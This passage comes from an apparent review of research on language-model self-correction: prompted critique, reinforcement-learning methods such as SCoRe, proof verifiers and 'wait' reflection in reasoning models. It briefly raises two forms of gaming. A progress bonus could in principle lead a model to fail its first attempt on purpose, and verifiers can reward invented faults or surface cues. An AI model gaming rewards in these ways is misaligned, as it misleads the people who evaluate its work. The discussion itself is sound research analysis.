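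Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 reached 24.7% at most. Checking each step separately helped to find mistakes but produced more false alarms in sound reasoning. This is expected with repeated checks, because a model that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag at least one step in 46% of sound 12-step solutions (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46).

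To test repair, Tyen and colleagues used software to cut off PaLM 2's reasoning just before a known mistake. Without any critique, the model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times if it kept producing the same text, and then continued to a new answer. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and spoiled 0% to 11% of the right ones. (Some right answers were at risk because they had followed from faulty reasoning.) Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7% to 16% of the right ones, so the gain came partly from knowing where the mistake was, not just from a second try.

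Tyen and colleagues then simulated mistake-finders of varying accuracy. On most tasks, the gains began to exceed the losses when the mistake was located correctly about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 fell short of that threshold on average. A small classifier they trained to find mistakes beat PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks but also fell short of the threshold.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, splits the process further, into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. Li gave three models the same 500 relatively complex GSM8K problems and studied the ones each got wrong:

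| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with its own guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Li reports an "Accuracy-Correction Paradox", in which the most accurate model corrects the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that strong models' remaining errors are deeper, such as misreading the problem, while weak models make more arithmetic mistakes. This may be true, but the data do not establish it. DeepSeek corrected five of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which covers most of the intervals for the other two models. If its true rate were 28%, the average for the others, it would still correct five or fewer of 30 errors about one time in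 eight. The evidence about how deep the errors are is also weak, because the models classified their own errors.

The models' rates of detecting and correcting errors differed widely in this experiment. Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many wrong answers as it had recognised as wrong, presumably by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 recognised most of its wrong answers but corrected few of them. However, Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that rejected every answer would score 100%, and GPT-3.5's 82% might partly reflect a tendency to call answers incorrect.

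The last column is relevant to Tyen's result. The abstract states that hints about the error's location hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight. The other two models made roughly half as many corrections when given their own guess at the location. Finding the mistake therefore seems to be the main obstacle, since a true location helps but a guessed one can mislead.

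### Answers that are easy to check

If judging is the obstacle, self-criticism should work best where judging is easy. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, which provides the most favourable recent evidence. They tested five models on seven measures: logic constraints, open-ended and multiple-choice questions from the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games.

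In the logic task, known as SAT, the model is given a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x14 or x19 is true", and must find values that satisfy them all. A problem with 19 variables and 40 short conditions has 524,288 (2¹⁹) possible combinations of values, but checking one combination only requires reading through the 40 conditions.

For the four measures with right and wrong answers, the table shows the percentage of all questions that revision fixed, followed by the percentage it broke:

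| Model | Logic constraints | Open-ended reasoning | Multiple-choice reasoning | Expert multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
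| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last column and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro in the others.)

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect of revision depended heavily on the task. The model first solved 177 of 234 logic problems. Revision corrected 42 of the 57 it had got wrong and made none of its right answers wrong, which raised its score from 75.6% to 93.6%. On the 400 multiple-choice reasoning questions, it first got 140 right. Revision corrected 51 of the 260 wrong answers (20%) but made 53 of the 140 right answers wrong (38%), so its score fell slightly, from 35.0% to 34.5%.

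Revision corrected more answers than it spoiled in 18 of the table's 20 cells, so most of these results pass the first test of deliberate behaviour, a clear change from 2023. The gains were statistically significant for every model on logic constraints and open-ended reasoning, but for only two of the five models on each kind of multiple-choice question.

Stav and colleagues tested whether revision helps more when answers are easier to check, using the 23 sub-tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored each sub-task for how easily someone could verify an answer without outside information. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. Scores for how much reasoning a sub-task needs had a correlation of 0.54 with the gain. After revision, accuracy rose by 13.4 points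 on puzzles about who is lying and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations, where there is little to verify. But the sub-task with the highest checkability score, matching brackets, gained only 3.1 points, and logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 despite a fairly low checkability score.

Two weaknesses limit what these gains show about reflection. The first is an unfair comparison between prompts. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues had already argued in a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations had led the field to overstate self-correction. Stav and colleagues cite this survey and checked that their revision prompts contained no new facts about the task. However, on BIG-Bench Extra Hard the first prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format, while the revision prompt told the model it could think step by step. Some of the gain may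 therefore come from ordinary chain of thought. On Humanity's Last Exam, both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the gains were between 1 and 7 points.

The other weakness is the lack of a comparison between revision and independent attempts using the same amount of compute, so the fourth test remains open. For multiple-choice questions, revision should have been compared with a majority vote over three fresh answers. For logic constraints, a vote makes little sense because different assignments can all be correct. If every problem were equally hard for Claude Haiku 4.5, two independent attempts would include a correct one 94% of the time, almost exactly the score that revision reached. But something would still have to pick out the correct attempt. The revising model seems to have done this well by itself, which is good evidence of useful self-checking, although in practice a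 few lines of code could do it perfectly.

In the word games, revision slightly improved most models' scores but clearly hurt one model's. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words on the board and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A model that changes nearly every answer is not telling good answers from bad ones. But small score changes in these games mean little, since Mistral Large's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though it never changed a guess.

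### Making the same mistake again

A model that reflects on its answer should at least avoid repeating the fault it has just described. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested this by asking eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions for people. In a well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. To be valid, a new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published item.

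Three language models graded the items, and an item failed if any of them rejected it. The model under test then explained each failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but the model retried only failed items, so this share could not fall. About 27% of the failed items passed on the retry, barely above the 23% success rate of first attempts. Retrying without reflection did as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, did better on average, but the difference was not clear for most individual models.

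Of the 567 retries that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as before. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote in its reasoning that it must not copy items from the test, but wrongly concluded that a riddle about lily pads was not one of them and submitted it. On the retry, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again.

A few kinds of failure were so common that 74.7% of failed retries would have matched the earlier kind of failure by chance, given the observed proportions. The observed 85% is about 11 points higher. That excess is enough to show that the advice did not steer the models away from their earlier faults, but the effect is much smaller than the 85% suggests. The graders were also imperfect, agreeing only moderately with human coders.

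Unlike a model in intrinsic self-correction, these models were told that an item had failed. An outside check therefore isn't always enough. A failed test on a program usually indicates what went wrong, but a model told only that its riddle is unoriginal still has to work out which riddle it resembles.

### When does a second look help?

The ChatGPT case study in *Beyond Surface Alignment* found that the effect of self-criticism depends on the model's starting accuracy as well as the task. The dissertation is from 2026, but the study appeared in April 2024 as *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, and its main model was GPT-3.5. As a control, the model read its four candidate answers without critiques before giving a final one. Adding the critiques lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 76.2%, but raised a measure of similarity to reference answers on TruthfulQA from 60.7 to 72.8.

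The researchers then added wrong candidates to see how the share of correct ones changed the effect of reflection. Reflection stopped helping once that share reached about 20% on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. A user who doesn't know the answers cannot calculate the share, and GPT-4 could not estimate it satisfactorily. The researchers suggest using agreement among the candidates as a substitute, and reflecting only when they disagree.

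With a repair rate f and a breakage rate b, revision raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy a satisfies

a < f/(f + b).

Revision raises accuracy only when a model starts below a limit, the accuracy at which it fixes as many wrong answers as it breaks right ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice reasoning, the limit is 34%, and the model lost slightly from a starting accuracy of 35%. For PaLM 2 on tracking shuffled objects, with the location of each mistake supplied, the limit is 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that PaLM 2's rates of fixing and breaking answers would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke no right answers on logic constraints, so revision can only help there. Both rates vary with the model and the task, so a developer has to measure them on questions with known answers before relying on revision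 elsewhere.

Asking a model to criticise its answer is most likely to help when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one, or when a test result or a person has shown that the answer is wrong and roughly where. It can also improve writing that has to meet requirements a reader can check in the text, if the first prompt stated them and the model still missed some. When checking an answer means repeating the reasoning that produced it, the model may repeat its mistake, and it is usually better to use the extra calls to generate new answers and take a majority vote.

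## Can a model be trained to check its own work?

Prompted revision failed in 2023 largely because models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Training might improve this judgment, and *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. The study first tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, before training, on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection. After each answer, a prompt told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because revision corrected 23 wrong answers but made 79 right answers wrong.

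### Why examples of good corrections were not enough

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of successful correction. Kumar and colleagues had the model generate these examples and used known answers to select them. One set followed STaR and kept cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last row of the table shows their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). "Fixed" and "broken" are percentages of all problems.

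| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections and right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs and right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

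Fine-tuning mostly taught the model to leave its answers alone. In the fifth row, the second attempt never changed whether an answer was right.

The mistakes in the examples also came from the model before training, and the trained model made different ones. In a related experiment on code, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro on pairs of wrong and right answers. It then repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by an older model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3% before fine-tuning. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

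Reinforcement learning solves the problem of outdated mistakes because the model trains on its current attempts. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second attempts, the model again stopped changing its answers. The model can earn the same reward on the training problems by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

SCoRe makes the second strategy less attractive, in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the base model would have written. The model therefore has to learn to improve on mediocre first answers. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for progress,

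α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 in total, keeping a right one earns 2, and spoiling a right one costs 1. In principle this encourages a model to fail on purpose and then correct itself. That does not seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Without the bonus, the second attempt reached 62.6% instead of 64.4%.

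One of the problems is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The trained model first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying. This gave 24, which leaves the correct remainder, 3. The model repeated the working with an easier calculation at the step that went wrong, and didn't mention its earlier mistake. A model trained with SCoRe can therefore improve its second attempt without writing any criticism of the first.

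Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Before training, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and afterward it raised accuracy by 4.4. A model that never changed its answers would therefore have achieved 11.2 points of that improvement. Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. Revision spoiled 30% of them before training and 2% after, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

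The gain of 4.4 points is still real, since revision fixed 29 answers and broke 7. Revision also helped more than extra attempts when both methods used 32 solutions per problem. Majority voting over 32 fresh solutions gave a gain of 7.4%, while generating 16 and revising each one gave 10.5%. SCoRe used known answers as an outside check during training but needed no such check afterwards.

Other impressive results depend on an outside check when the model is in use. In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on its own written reflections. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning tasks, it scored 38.2% on its first attempt and 71.2% after reflecting and retrying. But a program identified the wrong answers, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, and the untrained model reached 52.4% just by retrying its failures. The training clearly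 improved the model's corrections on this test, but on MBPP's programming problems the same version scored 29.6%, compared with 44.0% for simple retrying.

### Teaching a model to grade proofs

Comparing final answers can't show whether a proof is sound, and many proof problems have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade written proofs and used its grades to train a proof generator. Before the generator learned to check its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

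The training had three parts:

1. **Grading proofs.** An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for contest problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score s′ close to the experts' score s, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|.
2. **Checking the complaints.** A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's critiques, and Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a second verifier. This "meta-verifier" judges whether the alleged faults exist and justify the score. Once its verdict counted towards the first verifier's reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 by the meta-verifier's own estimate.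 The accuracy of the scores stayed the same.
3. **Writing proofs.** The generator writes a proof and then assesses it by the verifier's standards. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The second term is high when the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the generator fully reports the flaws and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. Reporting a flaw therefore increases the reward, but finding and fixing it earns about four times as much as reporting it.

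As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new graded proofs to learn to find them. At first, mathematicians graded the proofs with help from the verifier's critiques. Shao and colleagues then automated the grading. The verifier examines each proof many times, and every critique that reports a fault goes through several rounds of meta-verification. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no genuine fault is confirmed, it gets a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

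The final rounds were thus nearly a closed loop, although the verifiers that did the labelling had learned their standards from human graders. The system shows that a model can extend expert judgement to new proofs, but not that it can develop such judgement alone.

Shao and colleagues tested repeated refinement on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The generator wrote a proof, assessed it, and revised it until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. The proofs' average quality rose substantially with more attempts. When the generator picked the best of 32 final proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs were much better than the average. But the final verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had been trained to satisfy this kind of verifier. The researchers also did not compare eight rounds of revision with eight fresh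 proofs.

Human graders provided stronger evidence. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, experts gave the model's proofs 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. It solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and made minor errors on the other. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO.

These scores required far more computation than a single attempt with a few revisions. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised each of the 64 best proofs in response to eight different critiques, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds, which allows more than 8,000 proofs of one problem. The search stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 checks. The Putnam result combines a strong generator, extensive search and reliable selection, and it does not show how much each contributed.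 The selection worked well, since the proofs of the fully solved problems passed every check, and on the other problems the generator usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

### How far can a checker be trusted?

A verifier can agree with human graders for bad reasons. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes a crude rule for one collection of graded proofs. The rule rejected any proof whose problem contained the word "triangle" and accepted other proofs only if they contained a row of three dashes. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tended to separate sections with dashes.

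Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,000 human-graded proofs. They tested it on other proofs and on a balanced set of solutions with known final answers, where surface features were less useful. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that were correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the model accepted.

| | Precision, proofs | Recall, proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
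|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Untrained, different prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Training made the model a much better judge of proofs, but its precision on final answers barely changed. It mainly became stricter. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that it learned to recognise poorly written proofs and calibrate its scores without understanding the mathematics much better. The last row supports this, because changing the prompt had nearly the same effect as training.

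This was a smaller effort than DeepSeek's, and its reward depended only on the verdict. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is a partial defence because it withholds credit for invented faults, and the expert-graded competition results are hard to explain by style alone. Still, a rising score from a model's own verifier is weak evidence until an outsider has checked a sample.

Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia shows both the value and the limits of a checker. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier examines it and a reviser repairs small faults, all using the same underlying model. If the verifier finds a critical flaw, the problem goes back to the generator. The researchers had found that a model notices more of its mistakes when it reads a finished solution without the thinking that produced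 it, possibly because a long train of thought makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

Feng and colleagues compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same base model and explores several ideas in parallel. This is a harder test than comparing it with a single pass. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 95.1%. A chart in Luong and Mirrokni's *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (2026) shows Deep Think's best score at about 90%. On PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46% and Deep Think about 38%. Feng and colleagues could not control Aletheia's computation exactly, but it did better than Deep Think even at larger budgets. Checking and revising therefore seem to beat additional parallel thinking here, though five points on 30 problems is a small margin.

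The researchers also ran Deep Think on 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice the computation. This comparison favours Aletheia, because the researchers chose only problems that Aletheia had solved.

Those 13 came from a run on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned answers to 212, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them definitively. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The base model was weaker than the one in the later tests, and on very hard problems even a good checker will see mostly wrong answers. But the loop also makes the checker's errors more harmful, because it keeps producing solutions until the checker approves one or the budget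 runs out, which gives a persuasive wrong answer many chances to get through.

### Rewarding only the judgement

If learning to check improves a model's general reasoning, it should help with problems that the model solves in one attempt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models. Each model solved mathematics problems, and a program labelled its answers right or wrong by comparing them with known answers. The model then judged whether each of its answers was correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded these judgements but not the solutions.

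Chen and colleagues discarded problems that the model always got wrong and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without that balance, a model that got most problems wrong could earn a high reward by rejecting every answer. They compared the results with those of ordinary training on the same problems, which rewarded right solutions. The table gives average accuracy and length on six mathematics tests, and the share of correct verdicts on another model's solutions.

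| Model | Reward for | Problems solved | Tokens per solution | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were much shorter. This is surprising, but the smallest model gained little from training to solve, so that result was easy to match. Its majority vote was right on 52.2% of MATH problems before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

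Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve does not improve judging, but this holds only for the two smaller models. Learning to solve raised the 7B model's rate of correct verdicts from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as learning to judge did.

They suggest that the trained models check their reasoning at the right moments and waste fewer words on empty checks. To test this, they gave the 7B model partial solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. After training to judge, the model recovered and reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. This is good evidence of better error detection within a chain of thought. Part of the gain may simply come from practice at solving, since judging an answer often means working through the problem again.

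Alternating between the two rewards gave the three models scores of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. These were 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than with training only to solve, although the 3B model did just as well when trained only to judge.

### A critic that has seen the solution

Chen and colleagues' reward depends on whether a model's verdict was right, but not on whether it found the actual mistake. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train the model to find the mistake with a form of on-policy self-distillation. The teacher and the student both criticise a flawed solution, but only the teacher also sees a correct one, which makes the flaw easier to find. The student learns to match the teacher's critique and gets an additional reward for a correct verdict.

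Qwen3-8B served as both solver and verifier. The test problems were either hard (the solver got them right less than 20% of the time) or hardest (it failed all 32 attempts). The verifier either accepted a solution or explained what was wrong with it, and the solver revised rejected solutions for up to 20 rounds.

On the hard mathematics problems, the loop reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest, the trained verifier reached 5.5%, up to twice the untrained result. Science questions produced much larger gains:

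| Science questions | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 23.6% | 8.0% |

The trained 8B system beat a model about 30 times larger, but the larger model answered without revising. Fine-tuning the verifier on the teacher's finished critiques brought no gain. Kumar and colleagues had similarly failed with fine-tuning on corrections. Size mattered less than training, since a trained 4B verifier reached 26.4% on the hard mathematics problems, almost as high as the 8B verifier.

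Wu and Raghunathan measured the value of the verifier's explanations separately from its verdicts by replacing the verdicts with correct ones, so that the solver always knew whether its answer was wrong. On hard mathematics, the untrained model's explanations added 5.2 points over only telling the solver it was wrong, and the trained model's added another 3.2. At the same acceptance rate, solutions that the trained verifier approved were also three to five times as likely to be right as those the untrained verifier approved. With the untrained verifier, the approval rate rose from round to round while accuracy did not change.

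For the original solver, refinement worked better than making an equal number of fresh attempts and having the verifier choose one. It worked worse for a solver that had already had extensive reinforcement learning on single answers, apparently because that solver had never learned to use feedback.

### Better checking or better first answers?

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver too. They took the copy whose accuracy had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with the trained verifier. The solver answered a problem, revised its answer after receiving the verifier's critique, and earned a reward if its final answer matched the known one. Its first answers improved even without the verifier, from 36.7% to 47.7% correct on the hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training produced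 no gain.

When the solver practised with its own critiques instead, the accuracy of its first answers rose from 23.7% to 29.8% on both groups of problems combined, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. Most of the gain therefore came from practising revision with a reward for success, rather than from having a better critic.

The table shows how far training improved the first answer and how far it improved what revision added:

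| Training and test | Before: first → revised | After: first → revised |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, MATH | 52.6% → 41.4% | 60.0% → 64.4% |
| SCoRe, HumanEval | 53.7% → 56.7% | 52.4% → 64.6% |
| Trained verifier only, hard science | 11.5% → 11.4% | 11.5% → 42.4% |
| Trained verifier and solver, hard and hardest mathematics | 23.7% → 30.4% | 31.2% → 43.3% |

The fair baseline for SCoRe on MATH is 52.6%, the accuracy of the untrained Gemini model's first answers, because anyone using that model would have kept them. SCoRe's final accuracy was 64.4%, a gain of 11.8 points, of which 7.4 came from better first answers and 4.4 from revision. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8%, so training the model to revise added only 2.6 points over this simpler training, and revising required a second call to the model. On HumanEval, however, first answers got slightly worse and the whole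 gain came from revision.

In the third row, only the verifier changed, so the entire improvement comes from better checking and better advice. In the last row, the revised score rose by 12.9 points. Better first answers account for 7.5 of those points, and a larger gain during revision accounts for the other 5.4.

DeepSeekMath-V2's gains cannot be divided in this way, because its generator learned to write and assess proofs at the same time. Separating the two effects would require a copy trained on the proof score alone. For Chen and colleagues' models, the experiment with planted mistakes suggests that some of the gain comes from checking done before the answer appears. Because these models give only one answer, comparing first and second answers would attribute the whole gain to the first. Detecting the earlier checking requires examining the chain of thought.

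## Do reasoning models change their minds when they write "wait"?

While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, an intermediate version of the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started over from the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this an "aha moment" and reports a sudden increase in the model's use of "wait". The published excerpt ends as the model is about to repeat the second squaring, so readers can't tell whether starting over helped.

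DeepSeek's researchers claim that rewarding correct answers was enough for reflection to develop, and that reflection helped raise the model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

However, reflection was present before this training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" when tested on 500 MATH questions. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one replication in which self-reflection was present at the start of training, and another in which the model corrected itself without such exclamations.

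R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but how much more is uncertain. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's counts of ten reflective words did not adjust for response length. Use of "wait" spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and responses became much longer, so part of the spike may be due to longer text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found that more reflection in R1-Zero's responses did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

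### Evidence that reflective habits help

The best evidence for DeepSeek's view comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used identical reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. As Qwen improved, it more often checked its results (verification) and abandoned approaches that weren't working (backtracking), while Llama did little of either.

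Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong. When the examples were replaced with placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra room to write was not enough. As with the false sums that helped Misra and colleagues' model, the examples taught Llama a way of working that reinforcement learning could build on.

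This experiment changed the habits directly and measured the effect, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But Countdown is unusually well suited to trial and error, because a short calculation shows whether an attempt has reached the target. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another without them, so anyone counting reflective words would have missed that it was still searching.

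### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reflection changes an answer. They gave five sets of mathematics problems to eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and collected 3,427 responses from each. A separate language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such line as reflection. People who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the markings.

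More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more often on easy problems than on hard ones, which is evidence against deliberate behaviour under the second test, but they took longer to reach a first answer on hard problems.

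The 90% figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that is usually right at first has little to correct. Another of Kang and colleagues' experiments gives a better idea of what reflection is worth. They trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced a possible answer:

| Test | Full reasoning | Stopped at first answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% |
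| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% |

On MATH-500, stopping early more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector sometimes makes mistakes, which may account for some of the added errors. Even so, a user who needs reliable answers might prefer to let the model continue. Kang and colleagues did not test whether using the extra tokens for independent attempts would work better. Stopping early saved about 4,500 tokens per problem on average, while another attempt would use about 10,600 even if it also stopped at its first answer.

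Models trained on long, reflective solutions do improve, so Kang and colleagues looked for the reason. They took correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each solution, cut off after the first through sixth possible answers, and had the original model write a conclusion for each. The resulting training sets had different amounts of reflection but the same number of tokens, so the most reflective set covered only about half as many problems as the least reflective.

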